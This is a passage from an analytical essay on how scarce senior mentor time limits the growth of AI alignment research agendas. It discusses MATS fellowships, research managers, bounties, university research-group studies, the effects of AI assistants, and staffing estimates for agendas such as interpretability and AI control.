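| Alignment Research Center, minimum: 1 hour each | 8 | 1 | 6 |
| Alignment Research Center, often: 2 to 3 hours each | 16 to 24 | 2 to 3 | 2 to 3 |

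The same six hours a week could therefore cover anywhere from two to eight fellows. Demski's group meeting takes two hours however many people come, so a larger group needs less mentor time per fellow. Under his arrangement, six hours cover four fellows, but twelve hours cover ten. The formula for J doesn't account for this because it gives every junior the same number of mentor hours.

Pairing works because much of a mentor's effort goes into the project rather than the individual fellow. Nanda gives each pair 90 minutes, which takes 45 minutes of his time per fellow. Eight fellows in pairs carry out only four projects, however, so pairing lets a mentor train more people without necessarily answering more research questions.

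Demski and the Center both do theoretical work, so their longer mentoring hours fit the earlier argument that vaguer problems take more mentoring. This is weak support, because mentors choose how many hours to offer, and nobody has measured how many their fellows need. Some mentors offer less. In MATS's autumn 2026 programme, a stream on physical defences against engineered pathogens offered one weekly meeting of 30 to 60 minutes, although MATS tells fellows to expect at least an hour.

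### What the meetings leave out

Mentoring takes more time than the scheduled hours. Arthur Conmy, who mentors on interpretability, schedules one hour a week in group meetings. If eight fellows shared a meeting, he would have the least scheduled time per fellow of all the mentors. But he also fairly often arranges extra meetings with individual fellows and helps with obstacles between meetings. A mentor in AI control encourages daily updates by message. If reading and answering each one takes five minutes, eight fellows add more than three hours of unscheduled work a week. Paper drafts, references and the selection of fellows take more time.

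The largest omission is probably mentees who stay on from the previous cohort. Nanda told 80,000 Hours in September 2025 that he takes eight new fellows about every six months and can easily manage eight in one evening a week. But he isn't good at getting people to move on, so he had about 16 at the time, which he called "kind of an issue".

Under Little's law, a standard result about queues, the average number of people present equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by how long they stay. If eight fellows arrive every 26 weeks and stay for 12 weeks, a mentor has fewer than four on average. If they stay for a year, roughly the main programme plus a nine-month extension, the mentor has 16. At an hour and a half a week per pair of fellows, 16 fellows would take 12 hours of the mentor's week, compared with 6 hours for eight.

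A mentor who can guide eight people at once can't take on eight new ones every six months unless most of them leave promptly. If each person stays a year, the mentor can take only four every six months. Extensions may well be worthwhile, since a fellow who already knows the project probably gets more done in the ninth month than a new one does in the first, but each extension uses mentoring time that could have gone to a newcomer.

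### How Nanda chooses and guides his fellows

Nanda first asks applicants to spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability research problem and to write up what they learned. About 32 of them then join a five-week online programme with a stipend. For three weeks they study part-time, largely on their own, and try small projects with one another. They spend the last two weeks on a full-time research sprint in pairs. Nanda then picks about eight people, mostly based on their sprints, for 12 weeks in person, during which each pair writes a paper. Ha announced the same numbers for the summer 2026 stream in *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025).

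Before Nanda commits to weekly meetings, he has seen two weeks of each person's research, which is much better evidence than an interview. He told 80,000 Hours that he tries to select people who can already work fairly independently. They don't need experience in his area, since five of his eight fellows in summer 2025 were nearly new to interpretability.

This selection is a large part of why six hours are enough. Nanda's eight fellows have passed a demanding test and then a four-to-one cut, so they probably solve more problems alone than most juniors would. A mentor who gets only ten applicants for an unpopular agenda might need twice as much time to supervise eight fellows.

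Nanda can supervise this many fellows partly because he uses the meetings to apply his research taste, which takes years to acquire but very little time to use. An experienced researcher might need two minutes to see that a planned experiment can't distinguish between two explanations, and catching this saves the fellow a week. Fellows spend most of their time writing code, which Nanda leaves to them. He often doesn't read it and says he just hopes it isn't full of bugs.

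A bug can produce a striking result and go unnoticed however much people discuss what the result means, so a mentor who never looks at the code depends on the fellows to check each other's work. One relatively junior MATS mentor has told applicants that they would get a less experienced mentor, but one with time for things like code reviews.

Nanda's five-week programme also does something for the two dozen people who don't get a place with him. In summer 2025, five of them found other MATS mentors, and he helped eight to ten write papers based on their sprints. Conmy planned to interview people from the sprint whom Nanda couldn't take. One mentor's selection work can therefore save time for others on the same agenda. (It is also competitive and leaves people largely to themselves, which Nanda warns applicants that some find stressful.)

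By August 2025, Nanda counted 50 juniors he had mentored in three years, more than 30 papers from his MATS fellows, and 15 papers at top conferences. If each of the 30 papers had two fellows as joint first authors, there would be about 60 first-author places, or slightly more than one per person.

Those are impressive totals for someone with a full-time job elsewhere, but we can't tell whether the fellows lost anything by sharing him without comparing them with similar fellows who had more of his time. He had ten fellows in winter 2023-24 and planned for about eight in summer 2026, while MATS as a whole nearly doubled. Even an unusually quick, popular and keen mentor may level off at eight to ten new fellows at a time. But MATS decides how many places each mentor gets, so its allocations could be the cause.

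### Streams with many mentors

Anthropic and several other organisations also make senior researchers' time go further by pooling it. In the shared stream that MATS called the "megastream" in summer 2026 and the Anthropic Stream that autumn, dozens of mentors use one application and consider everyone who submits it. The mentors share tools and other infrastructure, so a new mentor doesn't have to set up a working environment for one or two fellows.

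A shared application form could save mentors a lot of reading time. Suppose 200 people would each have applied separately to five of these mentors. At ten minutes per application, the mentors would have spent 167 hours reading 1,000 applications. With a shared form and one reader per applicant, the reading would take 33 hours. Several mentors may read the same form, which would reduce the time saved.

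Pooling can also use more senior time, because many projects have co-mentors as well as a primary mentor. Some co-mentors attend only when needed, but others are as involved as the primary mentor. If two senior people attend a one-hour weekly meeting, the project uses two mentor hours a week. The fellows get a second opinion and someone to turn to when the primary mentor is away. Co-mentoring also lets a person who couldn't take on a whole project contribute an hour a fortnight. Some teams meet daily without any mentor.

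Pooling mentors works best when they understand one another's projects. The Anthropic Stream covers a wide range of experimental work on language models, and a researcher in AI control can probably give useful advice on a project about oversight. The only senior researcher on a small agenda has nobody to pool with, but might still divide the mentoring by seniority, as one biosecurity mentor does. That mentor meets the fellow for 30 to 60 minutes a week, and a postdoctoral researcher or PhD student from the mentor's group also gives feedback roughly once a week.

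### How many people report to one manager

Senior researchers often guide other people besides fellows. At the time of the 80,000 Hours interview, Nanda also led a team of about eight at Google DeepMind, so he was looking after about 24 people in total. The managers Kidd described at OpenAI and Anthropic each managed 10 to 20 people.

University groups are smaller. Cook, Grange and Eyre-Walker (2015), in *Research groups*, emailed 2,849 academics in British biology departments and got usable replies from 398 group leaders. The average group had 7.3 members including its leader, and the largest had 31. A typical group had three PhD students, two postdoctoral researchers and about one technician or assistant.

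Many people who report to a manager at an AI company can already run their own projects, and some guide others. Conmy, for example, leads a group within Nanda's team. Kidd's figures therefore don't show that one person can train 18 juniors. If a manager has 18 reports, of whom six are juniors who need 1.5 hours each a week and twelve need only 20 minutes each, the manager spends 13 hours a week on them. If all 18 were juniors, it would be 27 hours.

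### The dispute over MATS fellows

If mentors were taking on more than they could handle, the quality of fellows' work should suffer. In the comments on his post about founders, Kidd said that MATS's standard had risen with every programme for four years. Oliver Habryka strongly disagreed, saying it was very obvious to him that the median participant had got continuously worse over the last few cohorts. He thought half of the participants couldn't really explain, at the end of the programme, why AI might be an existential risk. He said recent participants might be better at machine learning but contributed less to the field than those in early cohorts.

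Kidd replied that job placements, scores on a standard programming test and mentors' ratings had all consistently increased. He thought the claim about half the fellows was wrong.

These claims are compatible. Kidd measured technical ability, while Habryka was talking about understanding of the danger, and a programme that moves from theoretical to experimental work, as MATS has, could easily improve fellows' technical ability while their understanding of the danger declines. Habryka said he didn't care much about additional machine-learning skill. Mentors' ratings interested him more, but he suspected they had risen because more of the mentors now wanted that skill and little else. He asked whether MATS had the ratings broken down by mentor, which would help to test his suspicion. Mentors also choose the fellows they rate, which may make their ratings more generous.

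Someone who attended both the summer 2023 and summer 2025 cohorts gave a more mixed account. They thought quality had probably fallen slightly and fewer people stood out in 2025, but the 2023 cohort also had more very incompetent people. Some 2025 fellows seemed never to have thought much about existential risk, though most were very concerned about it. A tougher selection process could explain the narrower range of ability if it removed the weakest applicants along with some of the odd but brilliant ones.

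Another commenter suggested that the first cohorts drew on people who had been interested in AI safety for years and were waiting for something like MATS. Once they had taken part, later and larger cohorts had to include more newcomers. I think this likely explains a good part of what Habryka noticed, and it has nothing to do with teaching.

Overstretched mentors would be a poor explanation for any decline in quality, because the number of new fellows per mentor fell from 4.0 to 1.7 between summer 2023 and summer 2025. Extensions offset some of that fall in workload. MATS also recruited many new mentors over the same period, so less experienced mentoring remains a possible explanation.

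### Evidence from university research groups

Far more data are available on university research groups of different sizes. Cook and colleagues counted the papers that each of the 398 group leaders in their study had published in the previous five years and found that output rises more slowly than group size. The number of papers was roughly proportional to group size raised to the power 0.57, so a group twice as large published about 48% more. Size explained less than a fifth of the variation in output between groups.

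This looks like the theory by Lucas in which each extra employee adds less, but Cook and colleagues found a different explanation. When they fitted the raw numbers, a straight line did as well as a curve:

papers in five years = 10.1 + 1.9 × (members other than the leader)

On this estimate, the eighth junior adds as many papers as the first. Output per person falls as the group grows only because the leader's own contribution, worth about five juniors, is averaged over more people. One leader with 8 juniors publishes 25.3 papers, while two leaders with 4 juniors each together publish 35.4, or 40% more. The 40% advantage is almost the same as in the earlier illustration of Lucas's theory, but here all of it comes from the second leader's own 10.1 papers, because juniors are no more productive in the smaller groups.

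Papers from larger groups weren't worse either. The average paper from a group twice as large had about 9% more citations a year and appeared in a journal with a slightly higher impact factor.

I would not conclude from this that overload is harmless. Able leaders attract more students and money, so the large groups in the data may have better leaders, which would hide any loss from spreading a leader's time over more people. Cook and colleagues also couldn't tell how much leaders of large groups contribute, and they measured what groups publish, not what their juniors learn.

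Xing, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Academic mentees succeed in big groups, but thrive in small groups*, studied what happens to juniors by combining a public database of who trained whom with publication records for 309,654 scientists in chemistry, physics and neuroscience. They defined a trainee's group as everyone the same mentor had trained within five years of that trainee's graduation. They compared the largest quarter of groups in each year with the smallest quarter, and counted a trainee as surviving in academia if the trainee went on to train at least one person within 25 years.

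In the 1990s, trainees from big research groups were 30% to 40% less likely to stay in academia than those from small groups. Physics World's *Early-career researchers in large research groups are more likely to leave academia* reports that in physics in 1990, 61% of trainees from small groups stayed, compared with 33% of those from big groups.

This matters for agendas because survival in this sense means becoming a mentor, the share that the growth formula depends on. Suppose a leader went from 4 juniors to 8 and their chances fell from 61% to 33%. The number who became mentors would rise only from 2.4 to 2.6, so twice the teaching would produce almost no more mentors. (The example borrows the rates from groups that may have differed by much more than a factor of two.)

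Among trainees who stayed in academia, those from big groups had more citations and trained more people than the others. In chemistry, but not in physics or neuroscience, this was enough to make up for those who left, so the average big-group trainee ended up training more people.

Xing and colleagues think the mentor's attention explains the difference in survival. In big groups, trainees who survived had written more papers with their mentor during training than those who left, but in small groups there was no noticeable difference. Trainees whose mentors published a lot were also less likely to survive, as one would expect if those mentors were busy. The effect of group size remained after Xing and colleagues matched trainees on factors such as the mentor's record and career stage.

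But mentors may write more papers with the students who already look likely to stay. Students who want a job in industry may prefer large, famous labs, and the study counts them as dropouts when they leave for industry. Matching can't remove differences in ambition that don't show up in publication records. The matching also used the trainee's own early publications, which the group may have influenced. The University of Copenhagen's *Larger research groups can hamper academic survival* (2025) reports that the later, published version covered more than 1.5 million researchers and reached the same two conclusions about survival and success. The bigger sample makes the results less likely to be due to chance, but it doesn't address these objections.

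A smaller study, *Mentoring practices that predict doctoral student outcomes in a biological sciences cohort* (Debray, Dewald-Wang and Ennis, 2024), measured attention more directly in a survey of 129 PhD students at Berkeley. Students who had more frequent one-to-one meetings with their advisers felt better prepared for academic careers and were more likely to be on track to finish on time, but they were no more likely to have submitted a first-author paper. Students in the largest and smallest labs saw their advisers least. The smallest labs may fit this pattern because advisers who neglect their students find it hard to keep a lab full.

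The survey can't establish cause, since students who get on well with an adviser probably arrange more meetings. Still, it suggests that counting papers, as Nanda's totals mainly do, is a poor way to measure what juniors lose when a mentor is busy.

### From years in a laboratory to 12 weeks

Fellows can tolerate much less neglect from a mentor than PhD students can. Over 12 weeks, a pair of fellows that meets Nanda every week gets 18 hours with him. If a mentor is unavailable for two weeks, the fellows lose a sixth of their mentoring and may spend that time on an experiment that wasn't worth running. The same absence would matter very little to a PhD student with five years to go. New fellows also arrive together, whereas a PhD student in a large lab can ask someone who joined three years earlier.

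The effect on careers may be weaker for fellows than for doctoral students. A doctoral student depends heavily on one adviser, but a fellow who got little attention can find another mentor within months, through an extension, a second fellowship or a job. I therefore expect fellows from large streams to leave alignment at much lower rates than those in physics. The finding that each extra junior adds as much as the last is also hard to apply to fellowships, because it covers five years of publications, whereas a 12-week fellow may spend a quarter of the time learning the methods.

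Large streams seem most likely to cause harm by making recommendations less informative. A mentor who sees 16 people in pairs and doesn't read their code may not know which person in a pair had the good idea, and so can't tell an employer.

MATS could learn more by comparing fellows who had the same mentor in larger and smaller cohorts. This would control for the differences between mentors that confound the university studies. Its double-blind reviews for extensions would be a fairer measure than the mentors' own ratings.

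## Whether anything can replace senior time

Pairing fellows and pooling mentors make senior hours go further, but a senior person still does the mentoring. Where mentors are scarce, some mentoring tasks could instead go to people who are easier to find, or to software. This makes room for more juniors only if the mentors would otherwise have done those tasks themselves, and often they wouldn't have.

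### Research managers

MATS used to offer its fellows optional one-to-one sessions on planning, productivity and careers. In autumn 2023 it tried something closer to management with the fellows of Ethan Perez, one of its mentors. A staff member met each fellow weekly to ask about progress, obstacles, computing needs and any feedback for Perez, then sent him a report. Perez said these reports provided almost all the value of the one-to-one check-ins, and MATS made research management its main form of support that winter.

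If a manager's notes can replace most of a check-in, mentors should have saved a lot of time. The winter 2023-24 survey asked mentors and fellows how many productive hours they had gained over ten weeks, and how large a grant they would have accepted instead of the service.

| | Median hours gained | Average hours gained | Total hours gained | Median value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentors | 4 | 8.9 | 130 | $3,000 |
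| Fellows | 10 | 21 | 1,200 | $1,000 |

Four hours over ten weeks is 24 minutes a week. Fellows estimated that their mentors spent a median of 2 hours a week communicating with them, or 20 hours over the programme. So five typical mentors would have had to combine the time they saved to guide one more fellow. In the earlier example of two mentors who each give 6 hours a week, an extra 24 minutes each raises the number of juniors they can guide from 8 to about 8.5.

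The mean time saved was more than twice the median, so a few mentors must have saved much more than the rest, and one of them might have had time for another fellow. Together, the mentors saved enough time for six or seven fellows at 2 hours a week each. But MATS was short of money for places that winter, so the extra time might not have enlarged the cohort.

The savings were small mainly because research managers did things that many mentors would have left undone. Of the mentors asked, 57% said they would "probably not" have spent the time themselves. Their fellows got extra help, but these mentors saved no time. A manager can even increase a mentor's workload. One mentor switched from group meetings to individual ones after fellows asked for this through their research manager.

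The mentors still valued the service highly, probably because they learned things from it that they wouldn't have found out alone. Fellows have a reason to hide problems from the person who will decide whether to recommend them. One mentor said the manager's weekly meetings revealed doubts and misunderstandings that the mentor would have noticed much later or missed. Catching a misunderstanding early may be worth far more than the few minutes saved.

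These are self-reports, and they were hard to make because each person had to imagine the same ten weeks without a manager. MATS didn't compare similar mentors with and without the service.

Research management also takes a fair amount of time. A manager's weekly meeting with one fellow lasts about half an hour, and follow-up takes roughly another hour. At that rate, supporting 50 fellows for ten weeks would take 750 hours, nearly six times as many as the mentors gained. This can still be worthwhile for an agenda, because managers don't need to be alignment researchers. One joined MATS after ten years in technical jobs in finance.

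Forty percent of the mentors who had a research manager suggested that the manager could use more research experience. A manager who can tell that an experiment is uninformative saves the mentor more time than one who can only ask whether it is finished, but the agenda is short of people with that judgement.

Research managers seem to matter more once the mentor steps back. MATS reported that research management was more helpful in the four-month extension to its main programme than in the programme itself, largely because mentors were less engaged and fellows had to be more independent. About three quarters of the 36 fellows in the extension published their work in some form. They had already spent ten weeks settling on a project with a mentor, so the managers were helping to finish research whose direction someone senior had helped to set.

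### Peers and courses

Among the winter fellows, 38% named mentorship as the most valuable part of MATS, and about 31% named their fellow participants. Many of those peers had come to work with a particular mentor, and the mentors had chosen them, so this result doesn't show that peers could replace mentors.

One fellow, whose mentor knew the project only in outline, reported getting enough guidance from another fellow, a research manager and conversations around the office. Another, whose remote mentor met them for 20 to 30 minutes a week towards the end, worked mostly alone with help from others, some of whom the mentor had introduced. But a fellow who rated mentorship highest said their research would have been much less valuable without the mentor's advice on directions. Peers can find a bug or explain a method, but they are less likely than a senior mentor to know that a research direction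 has already failed.

Courses replace a different part of the mentor's work, teaching material that is the same for every junior. Nanda's training phase that winter included lectures, reading groups and live sessions in which trainees watched him do research. Fifteen people joined without a stipend, and each extra listener at a lecture took almost none of his time. Fellows in interpretability also praised the area's software and tutorials. During the extension, they got stuck more often on research methods or the details of a machine-learning experiment than on basic programming.

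MATS had less success with a seven-week discussion course on AI safety strategy, led by alumni and other community members. More than half of the fellows wanted fewer sessions, and many wanted stronger discussion leadership. The fellows' ratings of their own progress also suggest a limit to what courses can do. On average, they thought their breadth of knowledge had improved by 1.93 points out of 10, but their research taste by only 1.35. A course can add breadth fairly easily, but research taste grew slowly even with a mentor.

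### Mentors with less experience

A programme can also require less experience of its mentors. AI Safety Camp, which is remote and part-time, lets anyone apply to lead a project, so it draws on a much larger pool than MATS does. Its organisers don't expect these leads to be able to mentor in general. A lead has to write a project plan, often with the organisers' help, explain how the work could reduce the danger from AI, and then take an active part in the project. The extra hours a lead puts in make up for some of the missing experience.

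This arrangement moves senior judgement to the start of a project. Suppose a senior researcher spends 3 hours improving a lead's plan and then half an hour every fortnight on a 12-week project, for a total of 6 hours. Guiding the juniors directly for 1.5 hours a week would take 18 hours, enough to cover three projects under this arrangement. The saving shrinks if the first experiment fails and the project needs a new question, because the lead then needs the senior researcher's help again.

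The camp offers a rough comparison, because its 2022 edition had many established mentors and later editions had few. A 2022 participant who later worked at Apollo Research thought the projects in a later edition looked no worse on average, but they had looked at the projects only very briefly, well before any results were available.

Later careers would be better evidence, but they are hard to interpret. The camp's alumni include Hobbhahn, but he also went through MATS before founding Apollo, so his career can't show that juniors do well without a senior mentor. One of the camp's organisers accepts that it is hard to tell how far its most successful alumni would have got without it. The organiser also argues that most of the camp's benefit comes from what participants learn, so the few papers it has produced directly are a poor measure of that benefit.

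Even fellows with good mentors don't always find work. About five months after the MATS extension, 11 of the 18 fellows who replied (61%) were working full-time on AI safety, and three had no work. MATS found no clear case of a fellow who planned to join a leading AI company and then did. Without similar figures for AI Safety Camp or SPAR, we can't tell how much a mentor's seniority adds. Kidd has suggested following people from several programmes over time, which would help if the study accounted for how strong they were when they applied.

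Programmes could also find mentors among their own applicants. In an online discussion of fellowships, one commenter reported seeing SPAR accept people who already had several publications in AI safety or had taken part more than once. If some of them are ready to guide beginners, admitting them as mentees takes up mentors' time and leaves the field without the mentoring they could have provided.

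None of these helpers can easily replace the mentor's recommendation. *MATS 9 Retrospective and Advice*, by a fellow in the programme's ninth cohort, advises newcomers to the field against applying for jobs during the main programme, because doing good work to earn a mentor's reference is worth far more. Some of the employers Teichman interviewed for MATS Research proposed trials of about four weeks, which would let them judge four or five times as many candidates themselves. These employers would need less help from mentors, but someone experienced would still have to watch each candidate work.

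### Paying for answers instead of mentoring

In *AI Safety has a scaling problem*, Boyd Kane proposed a way to do without mentors. *Industrializing a small field* summarises Kane as arguing that fellowships reject nearly all their qualified applicants because mentor capacity doesn't scale. Under Kane's proposal, researchers would post open questions on a public website, and organisations would offer bounties for answers. Anyone could try to answer a question and collect the bounty.

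Bounties would help juniors in two of the ways a mentor does. A junior choosing a project alone may waste months on an idea that an expert knows is a dead end, but a $10,000 bounty from Anthropic would show that someone informed wants the problem solved. Solving it would also impress the researcher who posed it, much as a good fellowship does. Kane points to open-source software and computer security, where companies already pay outsiders for solutions and hire some of the people who find them.

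Neel Nanda said that bounties wouldn't do much for the shortage of mentors, because checking a solution takes a long time and it is hard to write a question that is both important and precise enough for a stranger to answer. He expected an hour of his time to produce more research if spent mentoring MATS fellows than setting and judging bounties.

Whether he is right depends largely on how many bad answers arrive. Nanda spends 18 hours in meetings with a pair of fellows over 12 weeks. Suppose a good bounty question takes 5 hours to write and each answer takes an hour to check. If mentoring and the bounty each yield one good paper, the bounty saves him time with up to 12 answers, but with 40 it takes two and a half times as long as mentoring. Kane suggested that AI could screen out low-effort papers, for example by checking prior work and whether a paper answers the question. But AI also makes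 it easier to write a plausible paper that is wrong.

Kane had foreseen the problem of checking and suggested using a prediction market, in which people bet on future events. An organisation could bet that no paper answering its question would reach a certain number of citations. A junior who had written such a paper would bet the other way just before publishing, and would win the organisation's money if the paper reached that number. This leaves the checking to other scientists, but, as one commenter objected, citations favour people who already have academic connections, and a year is a long time to wait for feedback.

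Bounties suit questions whose answers are easy to check. Anyone can rerun a test of a lie detector, and a computer can check a formal proof, but a proposed definition of an agent might take an expert weeks to assess. Bounties would therefore be least helpful to the agendas with the vaguest problems, which also need the most mentoring.

Juniors also need money before they have an answer. One commenter on Kane's post, who wanted to do more alignment research, said they could justify nine months of work for a likely £20,000 bounty if they also had a grant of about £40,000 a year. Without the grant, they considered even a likely £60,000 bounty too risky, because they would be broke if they failed or someone else found the answer first.

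A bounty may not cost the funder less either. Nine months' salary at £40,000 a year is £30,000. If five equally good people compete for one bounty, each has a one-in-five chance of winning, so the bounty has to be £150,000 for the expected reward to match that salary. The same £150,000 would pay all five for nine months. The bounty saves money only if people underestimate the competition or are willing to work for less.

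Juniors would also have to pay for computing. The same MATS fellow who advised against job applications had once assumed that a salary would cover experiments outside the programme, but now thinks this is largely impossible. MATS budgeted $1,000 per fellow per week for computing in that cohort, and a few fellows spent more than $40,000 in three months. An investor could pay a junior's costs in return for part of the bounty, but would need to know which juniors were likely to succeed, and anyone able to judge that could award grants instead.

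### Three effects of AI assistants

AI assistants can save mentors time by answering juniors' questions, but they can also use up that time by producing more results for senior people to check. They can do work that juniors used to do as well, which changes what juniors are needed for.

Many questions juniors bring to a mentor are routine. One student without an academic affiliation, who had published a first paper in interpretability, said that AI systems had filled some of the gaps a mentor normally would, especially by giving fast feedback, summarising the literature and helping to improve experiments. The student still didn't consider them a replacement for real mentorship. Aher, Schmucker and colleagues (2025), in *AI Mentors for Student Projects*, tried to automate a task closer to a mentor's judgement, spotting problems in project proposals early, and ran a first study with 36 people.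 But the proposals were for computer science projects in education, where a teacher usually knows what a good class project looks like. In alignment, even experts disagree about which projects are worthwhile.

Under the earlier formula for mentor hours, a mentor could guide three times as many juniors if AI helped each of them solve 95% of their problems alone instead of 85%. That assumes the remaining problems take no longer on average than before. But AI will probably remove the five-minute questions first and leave the mentor with the ones that take an hour.

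A junior also has to know when the AI is wrong. Teichman's interviewees reported that senior engineers get much more out of AI tools because they notice badly designed code and correct it. Junior engineers often accept what the AI produces, and someone later has to rewrite it.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which studied about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding assistant, is more encouraging. Users mostly decided what to do, and Claude, its AI model, mostly decided how to do it. Users who knew more about the subject got more work out of each instruction and succeeded more often, but the gap between intermediate users and experts was modest. Junior researchers may therefore be able to use these tools well once they are competent, before they become senior. But the study counted a session as a success if it achieved what the user set out to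 do, so efficiently running a pointless experiment would have counted.

### How much research AI already leads

*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, estimates how much of the company's research and development AI was doing. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that Claude "led" about 26% of this work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading a task means doing most of it from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work, and did none of it fully autonomously.

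To produce the estimate, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how people did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the AI's role, so the figure relies on an AI's assessment of AI work. It also covers Anthropic's model development in general, and an alignment agenda could be easier or harder to automate.

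A mentor also works with a good fellow by giving a high-level instruction and then supervising. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, looked at Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier (reported in Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026), and thought that AI itself accounted for much of the speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. But a junior researcher gets well-specified tasks after the mentor has chosen and scoped a project.

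AI is also getting better at parts of the mentor's job. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) includes an experiment on difficult decisions about what to do next in real research sessions. Claude's choice was at least as good as the researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Fellows ask their mentors for this kind of decision every week. But picking the next experiment is easier than deciding that the question was a mistake, and Anthropic acknowledged large gaps in Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue.

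### More juniors per mentor, or fewer

The same Anthropic report found that human code review had become a constraint, because AI writes code faster than people can read it. Mentors could face the same problem with research results. In this illustration, a mentor has 6 hours a week. Without AI, each junior needs an hour of guidance and produces one result, which takes the mentor half an hour to check.

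| | Mentor hours per junior | Juniors | Results the mentor checks each week |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.5 | 4 | 4 |
| AI halves the guidance each junior needs | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| AI also triples each junior's results | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| Juniors then discard two results in three | 1 | 6 | 6, chosen from 18 |
| Mentor directs AI agents without juniors | – | 0 | 8 |

(In the last row, the mentor spends 15 minutes setting each task and 30 minutes checking the result.)

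AI can therefore raise or lower the number of juniors per mentor, depending on who checks the extra results. If the mentor checks everything, the agenda produces more knowledge, but the mentor has time for fewer juniors. Mentors can take on more juniors if the juniors can recognise bad results themselves. Checking is then the juniors' most useful skill, and Teichman's interviewees thought junior engineers often lacked it.

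Software might do some of the checking. Anthropic's monitoring system flags about 100,000 records of its AI agents' work each week for a closer look and passes only the 50 or so most urgent to people, IT之家 reports. A similar filter would help research mentors, but this one looks for dangerous behaviour, so it may miss a subtly false result about deception in language models that looks ordinary.

The last two rows also show that a mentor gets more checked results from working with agents alone than from guiding six careful juniors, who also need housing. Choosing agents may speed up the mentor's own research, but it gives the agenda no future mentors. MATS seems to expect juniors and computing to go together. Its winter 2027 budget gives each fellow more for computing than in stipend, though much of the computing may go to experiments rather than AI assistants.

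Whether juniors remain worth training depends on why mentors train them. Teichman's interviewees expected demand for juniors who mainly carry out technical work to fall within two to five years. Most of the technical organisations expected people who create new lines of research to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over day-to-day experiments. Winter 2023-24 mentors often named progress on their own projects as a benefit of mentoring, and they also often named helping new researchers. The second benefit lies largely in what the juniors do later, so AI reduces it only if AI also learns to choose problems well before today's juniors become senior.

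AI could also change how quickly juniors become mentors. A junior who can run an experiment in a day instead of a week sees more ideas fail in a year, which is how people acquire research taste. In the starting case of the growth formula, cutting training from three years to two would raise the growth in mentors from 10% to 20% a year. But juniors who let AI interpret their failures may learn less from each one. If the share who become mentors fell from 15% to 10% as a result, growth would return to 10%.

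## How particular agendas grew or stayed small

Some alignment agendas have well over a hundred researchers and others have three. If mentor time limits growth, agendas that gained mentors should have grown, and those that still depend on one person should have stayed small. Their histories partly fit this prediction, but one agenda grew too quickly to have trained its own mentors, and the leaders of another abandoned it just after finding a way to use more people.

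### Headcounts in 2025

The table shows staffing estimates for ten agendas from *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*. They are in full-time equivalents, so two people who each work half-time count as one. The last column is the number of papers and posts the review lists for the year.

| Agenda | Central question | Full-time equivalents | Papers and posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | Which computations do a network's parts carry out? | 100–200 | 33 |
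| Sparse coding | Which understandable features make up a network's activity? | 50–100 | 44 |
| AI control | How can people get useful work from an AI that is working against them? | 5–50 | 22 |
| Emergent misalignment | Why does training on one bad habit cause much wider misbehaviour? | 10–50 | 17 |
| Developmental interpretability | How does structure form in a network during training? | 10–50 | 14 |
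| Natural abstractions | How do minds form concepts, and can they translate between them? | 1–10 | 10 |
| Heuristic explanations | Can a formal explanation predict a network's rare behaviour? | 1–10 | 5 |
| Tiling agents | How can an AI modify itself without losing its goals? | 1–10 | 4 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | What does it mean, mathematically, for two agents to be aligned? | 3 | 6 |
| Agent foundations | What are agency, optimisation and goals? | no estimate | 10 |

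These estimates are rough guesses, since Arb Research spent about two hours on each entry, used only public information, and says its authors specialize in almost none of the areas. Some work is counted twice, such as a paper on what changes inside a model during fine-tuning, which appears under both sparse coding and another agenda. The entries for "pragmatic" and "other" interpretability list the same ten names and the same estimate of 30 to 60 people, so the estimate may be a single guess used twice.

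Comparisons are therefore safest where the ranges are far apart. Even the lowest estimate for reverse engineering is ten times the highest for heuristic explanations. But the figures can't show whether control is larger than developmental interpretability.

Counted by employer, about 620 people worked at 68 organisations focused on technical AI safety in 2025, after growth of roughly 21% a year since 2010. About 120 of them were in groups that mainly do interpretability, compared with eight in agent foundations, including two on Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda.

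This method puts everyone at an organisation under one heading. It lists all 40 of the people it counts at Anthropic under interpretability, but nobody at Google DeepMind, where Nanda's interpretability team works. It also misses people, especially at universities. It counts 10 people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a Berkeley group, but a researcher there estimated that the group had about 18 technical staff.

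### Three generations of interpretability mentors

Chris Olah, now at Anthropic, was the first senior figure in mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's inner workings, and Nanda worked on his team there. In the acknowledgements of *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda thanks the team, and Olah most of all, for mentorship "without which this investigation would never have happened". (Grokking is when a network that has only memorised its training examples suddenly learns the general rule.)

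Nanda then began mentoring people outside Anthropic, and had guided 50 juniors by August 2025. One was Arthur Conmy, a MATS fellow in 2023 who now mentors fellows himself. Mentorship in interpretability passed from Olah to Nanda to Conmy in about five years, or roughly two and a half years per generation, which is close to the three years of training assumed in the growth formula's starting case.

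But Conmy was not a beginner when he became Nanda's fellow. He had already helped to write *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), where he thanks three other researchers, including Buck Shlegeris of Redwood, for conversations that shaped the method. The acknowledgements in Nanda's grokking paper list 35 people for feedback and correspondence. A junior researcher on a three-person agenda has far fewer people to ask, so the number of official mentors probably understates the advantage of a large agenda.

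At the starting case's rate of 15%, seven or eight of Nanda's 50 juniors would have become mentors. Conmy has become one. Callum McDougall, who was in the same group of fellows, arguably has too, because he wrote much of the ARENA course. Many of the 50 finished too recently for a fair count.

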